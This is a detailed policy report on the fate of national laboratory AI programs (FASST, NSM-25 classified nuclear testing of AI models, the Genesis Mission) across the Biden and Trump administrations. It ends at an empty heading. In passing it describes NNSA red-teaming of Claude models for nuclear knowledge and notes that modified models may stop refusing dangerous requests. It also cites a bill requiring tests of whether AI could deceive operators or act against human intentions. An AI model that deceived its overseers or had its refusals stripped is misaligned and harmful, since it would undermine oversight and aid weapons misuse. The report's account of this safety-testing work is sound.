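# Continuity of national laboratory AI programs across the Biden and Trump administrations

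## What are the national laboratories, and what would count as an AI program surviving?

The national laboratories are 17 research institutions that belong to the US Department of Energy (DOE, or the Energy Department). The system grew out of the World War II effort to build an atomic bomb. The laboratories now maintain the country's nuclear weapons, run particle accelerators, work on fusion and batteries, and operate some of the world's most powerful scientific supercomputers. Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump both gave them a large role in AI policy, although Trump undid much of Biden's AI policy after returning to office in January 2025.

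Three programs make up most of this history. In 2024 Biden's Energy Department proposed FASST (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology), a plan to build AI systems for science and national security at the laboratories. In October 2024 Biden ordered classified testing of AI models in NSM-25, his national security memorandum on AI. Classified testing uses secret information in secure facilities to check models for dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge that could help someone with nuclear weapons. In November 2025 Trump created the Genesis Mission, a program led by the Energy Department to apply AI to science. Whether Trump continued Biden's work or started his own depends partly on what happened to each program and partly on what counts as survival, which is hard to decide without knowing how the laboratories work and who can start or stop a program there.

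### The laboratories and their stewards

Each laboratory answers to one office of the Energy Department, its "steward". The groups below follow the Department of Energy's *Office of Science Laboratories*.

| Steward | Laboratories | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Science | Ames, Argonne, Brookhaven, Fermi, Jefferson, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Princeton Plasma Physics, SLAC | Mostly unclassified science, with large instruments and supercomputers that outside researchers can use |
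| National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Sandia | Nuclear weapons, nonproliferation and other security work, much of it secret |
| Other DOE offices | Idaho, National Energy Technology Laboratory, National Laboratory of the Rockies, Savannah River | Nuclear energy, fossil fuels, renewable energy, environmental cleanup |

The Office of Science pays for most of the department's basic research. Congress gave it $8.24 billion for fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). The NNSA, a separately organized agency inside DOE, has only three laboratories. In fiscal year 2024 they spent about $10.7 billion in federal research money, half the total for the 16 contractor-run laboratories, based on figures in Gallo (2026), *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*,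 a background report for Congress.

The split matters for AI because the two groups can do different things. Testing whether a chatbot gives away nuclear-weapons secrets requires people who know those secrets, and most of them work for the weapons laboratories. A shared system for materials science or fusion research is a more natural fit for the Office of Science. The division is not strict, though. Pacific Northwest is an Office of Science laboratory that also works for the NNSA and the Department of Homeland Security, and Sandia did 29 percent of its work in fiscal year 2025, measured by cost, for customers outside DOE.

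### Who employs the staff

The government owns the 17 laboratories, but contractors run 16 of them. The Energy Department hires a university, a nonprofit or a company set up for the purpose to run each one. Stanford University runs SLAC, for example, and a University of Chicago company runs Argonne. The scientists and the laboratory director work for the contractor, as GAO's *Department of Energy* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, notes. The government itself operates the remaining laboratory, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. The usual reason for using contractors is that they can recruit more easily, because many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to them. These arrangements can last decades, and Gallo notes that Pacific Northwest has operated under the same contract since 1964.

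The laboratories are still not independent. The department sets their research objectives, keeps a field office of federal staff at each contractor-run site and can replace a contractor that performs badly. It did so at Los Alamos in 2018, although the University of California was part of both the old and new management teams. The Office of Science grades its ten contractors every year, and the grades help determine their fees and whether they win extra years on the contract, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Science National Laboratories*. Freedom over pay has not solved the shortage of AI specialists either. *The Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, still lists salaries among the obstacles to recruiting them. But because a contractor runs Oak Ridge, its staff keep the same employer when a new president replaces the energy secretary and other political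 appointees in Washington. Only the record of the programs can show whether that protected any AI work.

### Orders, laws and money

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to federal agencies. It has the force of law and stays in effect after the president who issued it leaves office, unless a later president, Congress or a court undoes it. A new president can generally undo it with another order. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) traces one example through four presidencies. In 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009.

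A presidential memorandum does much the same job under another title. National security memoranda are one type, and many of them are secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) explains that their names change with the administration, but a new name doesn't necessarily mean a different kind of document. Biden's "national security memoranda" (NSMs) became "national security presidential memoranda" (NSPMs) under Trump. In June 2026, a single sentence of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced Biden's NSM-25 and its associated guidance.

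Presidential orders and memoranda cannot supply money, because the Constitution allows spending only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law", and only Congress can pass such a law. A president can tell the Energy Department how to use funds Congress has already provided, within the purposes Congress set, but cannot add to those funds. NSPM-11's instructions are therefore "subject to the availability of appropriations". The Genesis order has the same limit. In *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) describe the order's first tasks as mainly planning, coordination and a demonstration using resources the department already had, and they expect anything much larger to depend on Congress.

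An order can also remain in force and achieve little. In January 2009 Obama ordered the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay closed within a year, and it was still open in 2024. So although an order is good evidence of what a president wanted, it is rather weak evidence that anyone carried it out.

A statute is harder to remove than an executive order because a new president needs Congress to repeal it. Congress can also write the substance of an order into a statute so that the next president cannot revoke it alone. An authorization statute sets up a program or permits an agency to act, and often names a sum that Congress may later provide, while an appropriation statute provides the money. Saturno (2023), in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, stresses that an authorization does not by itself fund anything. If Congress authorizes $100 million a year for an AI program and then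 appropriates nothing, the program is authorized but cannot pay anyone.

Congress also sometimes appropriates money for work that it never separately authorized, and the appropriation itself then serves as the authority. Most of the laboratories' money comes through annual appropriations, so a program that survives a change of president still needs funding in the next budget. Special funding also runs out. The 2025 budget law, for example, gave DOE $150 million for AI models, available only through September 2026.

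One source of funds depends less on decisions in Washington. Each laboratory adds a charge to the cost of the work it does, for DOE or for anyone else, and spends the proceeds on research ideas from its own staff. The Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026) puts this "laboratory-directed" research at $1.01 billion across 2,648 projects, or 4.25 percent of the laboratories' cost base. The three weapons laboratories account for two thirds of the money because they are bigger and set aside a larger share, between 5.5 and 5.9 percent, compared with 3.1 percent at Oak Ridge and 2.8 percent at Argonne. The American Institute of Physics reported that Congress, in a defense law for fiscal year 2016, required these NNSA laboratories to spend between 5 and 7 percent of their budgets this way.

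These funds let a laboratory try a new AI method before any president has a policy on it. The Institute for Progress' *Lab-Directed R&D at the National Labs* (2025) likens the laboratories to independent investors, whose early results often attract money from DOE headquarters later. But the department reviews every project before work begins, so political appointees could in principle influence which ones are chosen. The average project cost about $380,000 in fiscal year 2025, enough to keep a small team working on an idea but far too little for a national program.

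| Instrument | Who controls it | Can a new president undo it alone? | Does it supply money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | President | Generally yes | No |
| Presidential memorandum | President | Generally yes | No |
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | No | Only if it contains an appropriation |
| Authorization | Congress, by statute | No | No |
| Appropriation | Congress, by statute, usually every year | No, though the president proposes the next budget | Yes |
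| Laboratory-directed research funds | Laboratories, within limits from Congress and DOE | Not outright, though DOE must agree to each project | Yes, in small amounts |

### Five strands of continuity

Because different people control the orders, the money and the staff, a program seldom lives or dies all at once. It makes more sense to check five things separately:

- Legal mandate: does an order or a statute still require the work, or at least permit it?
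- Money: do appropriations or laboratory-directed funds still pay for it, and at roughly what level?
- People and machines: do the same teams still work on it, with the same computers and facilities?
- Function: does somebody still do the job for which the program existed?
- Name: does the government still use the old title?

Suppose a president orders a laboratory to build a hypothetical AI system called Lantern, which predicts which transformers on the power grid are about to fail, and Congress appropriates $20 million a year for it. The next president revokes the order, issues a similar one and renames the program Gridshield, but the same 30 researchers continue the work with the same computer and budget. The program has lost its name and original mandate, but its function, funding, staff and equipment have survived. Now suppose instead that the next president keeps the name and the order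 and praises the program in speeches, but Congress cuts its appropriation to zero. The researchers move to other projects and utilities stop receiving warnings, although the program still exists on paper.

Function is the most important strand because a program exists to do a job, but it is also the easiest to define too broadly. Almost any two programs look continuous if both are described as "AI for science", so the description has to be narrow enough that a program could fail to meet it. Testing AI models for nuclear-weapons knowledge is specific enough, but leadership in AI is not. Money is easier to check, but a department can relabel spending it had already planned. Continuity of people and machines can also be misleading. A supercomputer that a laboratory ordered years earlier will probably keep running under any president, so its survival is weak evidence that the AI program using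 it also survived.

A name is the weakest evidence of whether a program survived, though a name change sometimes signals a larger change. In December 2025 DOE renamed the National Renewable Energy Laboratory the National Laboratory of the Rockies. It stayed in Colorado and remained one of the 17 national laboratories, but officials presented the new name as a change of mission as well (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Renames NREL “National Lab of the Rockies”*, 2025). Only the laboratory's budget and projects can show how much its work changed.

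### Timeline

- July 16, 2024: DOE publishes its plan for FASST in the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).
- October 24, 2024: Biden issues NSM-25.
- January 20, 2025: Trump begins his second term.
- July 4, 2025: Trump signs the budget law that contains $150 million for AI models at DOE.
- November 24, 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14363, which creates the Genesis Mission.
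- February 2026: DOE lists its first Genesis research goals, in the American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026).
- March 2026: DOE invites applications for Genesis projects, as Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026) later recounted.
- June 5, 2026: Trump signs NSPM-11, which rescinds and replaces NSM-25.
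- July 22, 2026: DOE announces 278 Genesis projects and, by the count of the Department of Energy (2026), over $800 million in partner commitments.
- August 21, 2026: the Genesis order's 270-day deadline for a first working demonstration falls due.
- November 24, 2026: the Genesis Mission completes its first year.

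## What did the Biden administration propose with FASST, and how far did it get?

The Energy Department's FASST plan covered large AI models and the datasets and supercomputers they need. The department announced it in May 2024 and still described it as "proposed" in December, six weeks before Biden left office. Laboratory scientists had been working towards something like it since 2019, during Trump's first term, and some of the planned work was already under way when the department announced FASST.

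### Laboratory AI work before 2024

Rick Stevens, who ran Argonne's computing directorate and helped design FASST, traced the plan's origins in *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, slides he presented to a DOE advisory committee on May 29, 2024. His history starts with a round of workshops in 2019. In 2020, a committee that advises the Office of Science on computing recommended a major program of AI for science, and a second round of workshops followed in the summer of 2022. By his count, more than 1,300 researchers contributed.

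In the last weeks of Trump's first term, Congress passed a defense law that directed the energy secretary to run an AI research program. PolicyRisk, a website that reproduces federal statutes, lists authorized funding of $200 million for fiscal year 2021, rising each year to $262 million for 2025.

AI itself changed a lot between the two rounds of workshops. Language models and image generators had arrived, and AI had predicted the structures of a vast number of proteins. Stevens also saw a trend towards fewer and more general models, and the planners arranged the 2022 workshops to reflect it, around six uses of AI:

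- predicting the properties of materials and molecules, and working backwards from a wanted property to a design
- running robotic laboratories that choose and carry out their own experiments
- replacing slow simulations with fast approximations
- writing and translating software
- predicting and controlling complicated systems such as reactors and power grids
- foundation models for scientific knowledge, meaning large models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks

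The workshops led to *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, which Argonne National Laboratory published in May 2023. Both bills that Congress later considered would have required DOE's AI strategy to be consistent with the report.

The Office of Science's laboratories also had two exascale computers, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne. Each could do at least a billion billion calculations a second. The Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology* (2024) states that the department owned the world's two fastest public supercomputers.

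Argonne had designed Aurora with AI in mind, and by May 2024 its staff were organizing AuroraGPT, a foundation model for science. The project's eight working groups covered every stage from preparing data and training the model to evaluating it, adjusting its behavior and distributing it. Stevens mentioned several other early efforts to build scientific foundation models at the laboratories. The NNSA's computing program also planned to use machine learning in weapons work, where data can be scarce and accuracy requirements are likely to be much stricter than in industry.

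Some laboratory work with companies had already produced results. Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* reports that the department and Microsoft had developed a proof of concept for a new battery material that uses 70 percent less lithium.

Biden's executive order on AI, of October 30, 2023, then directed DOE to build ways of testing AI models for nuclear and other dangers, work with outside partners on foundation models for science and energy, and set up an office to coordinate AI across the laboratories. That office, the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, opened in December 2023 and later ran FASST. According to *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024), from the American Institute of Physics' news service, Stevens told the advisory committee that DOE now had a mandate to pursue FASST's objectives, but only with funds Congress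 had already provided.

### Why should the government build its own models?

Supporters of FASST argued that American companies led the world in commercial AI, but that the government had fallen behind in the kinds of AI that companies had no reason to build. Stevens thought Washington had concentrated on reducing the risks of AI and had invested too little in using it outside defense. "The private sector is not going to do the lifting for science," he told the committee, because companies were interested but could not afford to train their models on the huge quantities of data that DOE's instruments produce. Helena Fu, who directed the new office, told Axios that FASST would take on problems that companies would not or could not invest in.

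Stevens also argued that if the government meant to regulate AI, it would need people who understood the technology and did not work for the companies it was regulating, and that DOE could supply them.

The claim that companies won't do this work was too broad even in 2024, at least for fields such as materials and biology where a discovery can make money. Stevens's own slides that year included MatterGen, a Microsoft model that designs materials. In 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wrote that industry had so far led in developing AI models for science, and that several startups had raised significant capital for automated laboratories, a field the national laboratories pioneered.

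The argument is much stronger for nuclear weapons, where most of the data are secret, and for data that come only from DOE's accelerators and other large instruments. But Divyansh Kaushik, a technology policy analyst at the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, warned that if DOE alone held the models trained on classified data, an adversary would have a single target to attack.

### The four pillars

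The Department of Energy's September slide presentation, *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024), divides FASST into four parts: data, computing, models and applications. The department's descriptions are ambitious but give few numbers. Stevens gave some in May, although he offered them as a "sketch of a plan" and DOE did not adopt them as policy.

**AI-ready data.** DOE would turn its classified and unclassified scientific data into what it hoped would be the world's largest high-quality collection of datasets for AI, and let partners use them to train and test models. Stevens's target was 1,000 trillion tokens (small pieces of text or other data) over five years, a tenth of them from particle accelerators. By his figures, Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion. Preparing the data would take a lot of work by people as well as computers, and he warned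 that if it arrived late, everything else would too. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, questioned the meaning of "AI-ready" in his notes on FASST.

**Computing.** DOE would build more energy-efficient supercomputers for AI, along with networks and storage. Stevens said that building the FASST models could "completely consume" both of the Office of Science's exascale computers, which thousands of other researchers depended on. So he wanted separate systems with about ten times the AI computing power of the exascale machines, and as much again across about ten sites to run the finished models for users.

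**Safe, secure and trustworthy models.** Stevens sketched 11 foundation models for subjects including particle physics, biology, the electric grid, carbon management and nuclear security. One would draw on the scientific literature, help generate hypotheses and coordinate the others. He expected each model to need around 100 people. The department also hoped to learn how very large models behave by building them, so that it could predict and manage unexpected abilities. This general AI safety research was separate from the nuclear-risk testing that Biden ordered that October.

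**Applications.** Scientists would adapt the models to tasks such as finding battery materials made from abundant elements or designing cancer drugs. Some models would direct automated laboratories, whose results would become training data for the next models. Stevens suggested that teams start at once with models that companies had already released openly, rather than wait for DOE's own, and replace them as better ones became available.

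His schedule for the five years is below. An "AI exaflop" is a billion billion calculations per second at the lower precision that AI uses.

| Fiscal year | AI hubs | Foundation models | Applications | Computing (AI exaflops) | Active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 2027 | 9 | 6 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2028 | 12 | 8 | 30 | 200 | 5,000 |
| 2029 | 12 | 10 | 40 | 500 | 10,000 |
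| 2030 | 12 | 12 | 60 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

Computing power would have grown fiftyfold in four years, and Stevens thought DOE would need about 2,000 more staff. He gave no cost estimate, saying only that FASST would "fit" within the $32 billion a year that a bipartisan Senate group led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had just proposed for all non-defense AI research. That is a loose limit, since $32 billion is nearly four times the Office of Science's annual budget.

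### From the announcement to the request for information

Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced FASST on May 7, 2024, at an AI exhibition in Washington. He asked the audience to imagine a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry". The department released few details. Kaushik called it arguably the Biden administration's most important AI initiative so far, but thought it would need tens of billions of dollars over five years. A former congressional staffer told Axios that the laboratories had discussed support on that scale in briefings the year before, which suggests they were seeking money well before FASST was announced.

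A much smaller figure, $455 million, was circulating that spring. DOE had asked Congress for that amount for AI in fiscal year 2025, 53 percent more than it had spent in 2023. Kaushik described this as a starting point for FASST. But Biden had sent his budget to Congress on March 11, two months before the announcement, and the $455 million covered AI projects across the department, so it did not represent the cost of FASST.

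On July 16 the Department of Energy published its roadmap for FASST. *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2024) promises "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems" and presents FASST as an extension of the department's long role in supercomputing. The roadmap set out the four pillars but did not set a schedule. Lockwood wrote that he did not know the schedule "because it is not funded".

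The department's next step, on September 12, was to publish a request for information, a notice that invites comments before an agency decides what to do. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024) sought comments from universities, AI developers, data center companies, startups, investors and small businesses, among others, mainly on how DOE could use its existing laboratory resources and work with outsiders.

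Replies were due on November 11, six days after the presidential election. In December the Department of Energy reopened the comment period until February 17, 2025, four weeks into Trump's term. Its *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024), signed by Fu, attributes the extension to "overwhelming public interest" and several requests for more time. Her staff may have expected the next administration to want the answers, or the extension may have been routine, since extending a deadline takes little effort and doesn't oblige anyone to read the replies.

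### What one industry group asked for

SIIA's *Comments of the Software & Information Industry Association* (2024), a detailed reply from a trade association with nearly 400 member companies, addressed each of the four pillars. SIIA enthusiastically supported FASST, but it had a commercial interest in some of its answers and cannot speak for the universities or laboratories that DOE also wanted to hear from.

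SIIA drew on the 2023 workshop report to list the obstacles involving data. DOE facilities managed their data in different ways, often following practices specific to one field, and lacked common tools for sharing it. SIIA recommended standards that would let datasets from different laboratories work together, and privacy technologies that allow a model to learn from sensitive data without gathering it in one place.

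SIIA's advice on computing would have changed the plan most. SIIA thought DOE made too little use of commercial cloud services and that it would be "impossible" to reach the scale of FASST without them. It wanted DOE to buy from several providers, to avoid depending on any one, and to look into processing classified data on commercial systems. Stevens's sketch included partnerships with cloud companies, but its main targets were for new AI systems deployed for DOE. SIIA's recommendation is unsurprising, since its members sell software and cloud services, but it was reasonable because Stevens himself had said that the existing supercomputers were not enough.

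SIIA agreed with DOE that the market had done too little to develop foundation models for science. It suggested energy efficiency, nuclear power, fusion and the electric grid as applications.

### The Department of Energy AI Act

FASST needed legislation to become more than a label for existing work. On July 10, 2024, six days before the roadmap, Senators Joe Manchin of West Virginia and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska introduced a bill. Murkowski is a Republican, and Manchin, who chaired the Senate energy committee, had recently left the Democratic Party to become an independent. They based their case on the laboratories. *Murkowski, Manchin Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Advance Department of Energy AI Research* (2024), the announcement from Murkowski's office, refers to "harnessing the existing National Laboratory infrastructure and workforce". In a statement to reporters quoted by Utility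 Dive, Manchin said that using the laboratories "instead of starting from scratch" would save taxpayers money and time.

The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) names FASST and copies its four parts almost exactly. In the version that Manchin and Murkowski introduced, DOE would have had to:

- set up a central AI program within 180 days
- choose laboratories, by competition, to host at least eight AI research centers, each with at least $30 million a year for five to seven years
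- hire and train at least 500 new researchers
- run a program to assess the risks of AI systems, including whether they could help with nuclear weapons, deceive their operators or act on their own against human intentions

The bill would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in all. The annual amount was nine times what the existing statute authorized for DOE's AI research in 2025, and more than a quarter of the Office of Science's budget. Even if the bill had passed, Congress would have had to appropriate the money separately.

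The House bill was more modest. In September, Brandon Williams, a New York Republican, and Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024). It would have rewritten the AI program that Congress created at the end of Trump's first term and authorized $300 million a year for six years, an eighth of the Senate's annual figure. The bill covered much of the same ground, including shared datasets, computing and trustworthy AI, but did not name FASST. The House Science Committee approved an amended version by voice vote, which suggests there was little strong opposition on the committee.

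Manchin's committee approved the Senate bill on November 19, two weeks after the election, but replaced the whole text. The new version kept FASST, the eight centers and the 500 researchers. It left out the $2.4 billion a year, the centers' guaranteed $30 million, and a rule that at least a tenth of the money go to education and training. The only funding it authorized was an unspecified amount for a new section on screening laboratory visitors from countries that the government considered a security risk.

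The $12 billion figure in some accounts of FASST therefore comes from the July bill. By November the committee was willing to require the program but not to specify its funding. Its reasons are hard to establish because it reported the bill without a written explanation, according to the legislative tracker LegiList.

The bill went onto the Senate's calendar on November 21 and got no further. Like all unpassed bills, it expired when that Congress ended, in early January 2025. *Department of Energy AI Act*, an entry in AGORA, a Georgetown-run database of AI legislation, lists the House bill as defunct too.

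Both bills more likely ran out of time, as most bills do, than failed because Republicans rejected a Biden program. A Republican led the House bill, and AIP's *Department of Energy AI Act*, a tracker page on the Senate bill, lists only one cosponsor, also a Republican. But one cosponsor is very little support for a $12 billion proposal, and senators seem to have liked the idea of AI at the laboratories much more than any particular price.

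### Did any appropriation name FASST?

Congress got no further than a committee report. On August 1, 2024, the Senate Appropriations Committee published *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Bill, 2025* (2024), its report on the bill that would have funded DOE for the next year. According to the Computing Research Association (2024), which represents computer science departments and laboratories, the committee supported FASST by name. It recommended a new $100 million budget line for AI and machine learning, and said that at least $160 million should go to AI across the Office of Science.

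A committee report describes what the committee wants an agency to do, but only the bill could provide money, and Congress never passed it. Instead, on March 15, 2025, Trump signed a full-year continuing resolution, a law that funded DOE for fiscal year 2025 mostly by extending the previous year's spending. The previous year's appropriation dated from March 2024, before DOE had announced FASST, so it appears that no enacted appropriation ever named the program.

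Even the senators who praised FASST were thinking of sums in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, close to what DOE was already spending on AI. The department's request implies that it had spent about $300 million on AI in fiscal year 2023, the year before FASST existed.

### Did it get beyond the planning stage?

IFP wrote in its 2026 essay on the Genesis Mission that FASST "never got beyond the planning stage", which is accurate. FASST had an office to run it, a roadmap and a request for comments, but it never had its own statute or appropriation. There is no sign that DOE opened any of the planned hubs or bought a supercomputer under the FASST name. Lockwood later marked his notes as historic and wrote that Genesis had replaced FASST.

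Timing explains part of this. Stevens's first targets were for fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, so FASST would have had little to show by January 2025 even if Congress had funded it promptly. The program had only eight months, and DOE spent more than four of them waiting for comments or reading them.

Much of the laboratories' AI work was well past planning, so IFP's judgment does not apply to their AI work in general. AuroraGPT had its working groups, both exascale computers were in place, and NNSA staff were already testing AI models for dangerous knowledge under the 2023 executive order. FASST was supposed to build on these efforts, but they should not be counted as its first stage, because they started without it and drew on budgets and instructions that did not depend on it. FASST would have added scale, with ten times the computing power and thousands more people, and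 this was the part that needed money from Congress.

If Argonne's staff kept working on AuroraGPT after January 2025, that would show that laboratory research had continued, but not that Trump had kept a Biden program. Trump had very little of FASST to cancel. The 2023 executive order remained, which he could revoke on his own, as did the AI research statute from his first term, which authorized funding only through fiscal year 2025.

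## What AI testing did the 2024 security memorandum give the laboratories, and what is left of it?

NSM-25 required the Energy Department to find out whether AI models could help someone make a nuclear weapon or a radiological one, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. This was a much narrower job than FASST would have given the department. Congress did not have to create a program for it, because the NNSA already paid for people with the right knowledge. Biden signed the memorandum on October 24, 2024, twelve days before the presidential election. It was in force for 88 days under him and 501 days under Trump, and every deadline it set for the nuclear tests fell after Biden left office.

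### What the memorandum required

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave the department, acting mainly through the NNSA, 120 days to "seek to develop" a way of testing models rapidly and systematically. The words "seek to" left some room for failure. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, had the same deadline but was told simply to develop tests of whether models could assist cyberattacks.

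The NNSA's testing system had to include:

- computers that could run both classified and unclassified tests, using secret nuclear data and intelligence about threats where necessary
- automated evaluations, which put a prepared set of questions or tasks to each model, and which staff would have to keep up to date
- an interface for red-teaming, in which experts deliberately try to draw dangerous output from a model
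- technical and legal arrangements for moving models into the test facilities quickly and securely

The models could belong to the government or to a company, or they could be open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

The memorandum gave the NNSA 180 days to become able to complete an initial evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. Staff would test the model largely as received and, where appropriate, again after fine-tuning (extra training on selected material) or other changes that might make it more capable. Testing modified versions matters because anyone who steals or downloads a model can also modify it, and may be able to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

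The department then had to send the president an assessment at least once a year. It would summarize each nuclear evaluation from the previous 12 months, recommend any corrective action and comment on whether the testing methods were adequate. Asking about the methods was sensible, since this kind of testing was new and a dangerous model can pass a poor test.

Plans for testing AI for chemical and biological weapons risks were at an earlier stage. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute (AISI) had 210 days to write a roadmap for future classified evaluations. Among other things, they had to consider how to keep anyone from mistaking the tests for an American effort to develop such weapons. The Energy Department also had to set up a pilot project with the experts and facilities to run classified tests in this area.

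| Time allowed | Date | What was due |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | February 21, 2025 | System for testing models for nuclear and radiological risk |
| 180 days | April 22, 2025 | Initial evaluations within 30 days of receiving a model |
| 210 days | May 22, 2025 | Roadmap for classified chemical and biological evaluations |
| 270 days | July 21, 2025 | First yearly nuclear assessment for the president, and the chemical and biological pilot project |

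The earliest of these dates came a month after Trump's inauguration. Biden's officials could do most of the preparation for it, but they left office before any of the work reached its first report.

NSM-25 also gave the Department of Energy tasks closer to FASST, such as considering large-scale AI when planning new computing facilities. The department's statement the next day, *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), presented the memorandum as building on FASST, although the testing had started before FASST.

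### Why the tests need cleared staff and secure rooms

If a chatbot gives a long, confident answer to a question about nuclear weapons design, most people cannot tell whether it is right. A wrong answer might be harmless or even set a would-be weapon maker back. Someone has to compare the answer with what weapons designers know, and the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 keeps much of that knowledge secret as "restricted data". The people who check the answers therefore need security clearances, and they cannot simply send an AI company the material they check against.

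The questions may need protection as well, because a well-chosen question can reveal which technical problems matter. The answers may need it too, because a model trained only on public material might still put together something that the government treats as secret, and the record of the conversation would then need secure storage. NSM-25 required the yearly assessment to include any steps necessary to prevent models from disclosing restricted data.

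It is therefore easier to move the model to a government computer than to take the secrets to the company. But a company's best model is also valuable and confidential, and the company will want to know who can copy it once it is there. The memorandum therefore asked for legal arrangements as well as technical ones.

Wendin Smith, then the NNSA's head of counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios in November 2024 that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated" for these evaluations. The claim is hard to dispute, because a company cannot lawfully build its own collection of nuclear weapons secrets. It can, however, hire biologists to test a model for dangerous knowledge of biology, since universities and industry employ many of them.

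### How three agencies divided the work

NSM-25 made AISI the main point of contact for AI companies. AISI would lead unclassified tests of models before their release, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models' ability to act on their own. The memorandum excluded nuclear risk from AISI's tests and assigned it to the Energy Department. It assigned classified cyber tests to the NSA.

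Agencies that tested models had to share their results with AISI within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If an agency found that a model could seriously endanger the public, AISI would normally tell the developer. This gave a company dealing with several agencies one office to talk to, although that office might not be able to explain all the evidence behind a nuclear finding.

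The NNSA could download an open-weight model without asking, but it could test a company's private model only if the company agreed. NSM-25 did not give the NNSA power to block the release of a model that did badly in testing.

The Energy and Commerce departments had agreed on a similar division of AI testing before Biden signed NSM-25. Their agreement, the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), took effect that August, but the department did not announce it until October 30, according to its *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024). Energy would lead classified and unclassified nuclear evaluations, before and after a model's release, and would also carry out chemical and biological ones. Commerce would negotiate access with companies for both departments. Laboratory staff would take part at the direction of the Energy Department or the NNSA.

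On paper, this agreement is more likely than NSM-25 to outlast a change of president. It runs for five years, until August 2029, and rests on the departments' ordinary statutory powers, though its background section cites Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. But it is weak because it is not legally binding, commits no money, and lets either department leave with 30 days' notice.

### What the NNSA had already tested

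The best-documented nuclear-related AI tests involve Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA experts had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024, six months before NSM-25. They later tested its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot program that would run through February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

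Anthropic did not publish the findings because they were sensitive. It planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests. The public therefore knows that the tests happened, but not how much information about nuclear weapons Claude had, how often it refused to help, or whether the experts learned anything new.

The testing began before NSM-25, which tried to turn an existing pilot with one company into a permanent service with fixed turnaround times and yearly reports to the president. If Trump's officials dropped the memorandum, they would remove the instruction to expand and report, but the NNSA could return to the testing it was doing in the summer of 2024.

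Axios wrote in November 2024 that it was unclear whether partnerships like this one would survive the transition to Trump. It pointed to Elon Musk, then close to the president-elect, as an unpredictable influence. Musk had long warned about the dangers of AI but was also promoting his own, deliberately permissive chatbot.

### The taskforce kept its name

Two weeks after the election, AISI announced Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), a group to coordinate tests across the government. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the announcement from AISI's parent agency, NIST, describes the group as a way of carrying out NSM-25. The first members came from the departments of Defense, Energy, and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. In December, PNNL (2024) reported that ten of the 17 national laboratories had joined, including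 Pacific Northwest.

The members were to develop new evaluation methods together and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. The subjects included nuclear and radiological security, as well as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses.

TRAINS survived the change of president. The Trump administration turned AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to a note that NIST added to the old announcement in May 2026, the taskforce had continued to expand under CAISI and included participants from more than 10 agencies. Such growth under the original name is unusual for a group that Biden's officials set up in the last weeks of his term to carry out one of his orders.

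The note is better evidence about membership than about testing. It does not give the number of models tested or list the current members, so it cannot show whether all ten laboratories are still active or whether the group has done any nuclear work since 2024. It also dates from a month before Trump rescinded NSM-25.

### The nuclear classifier

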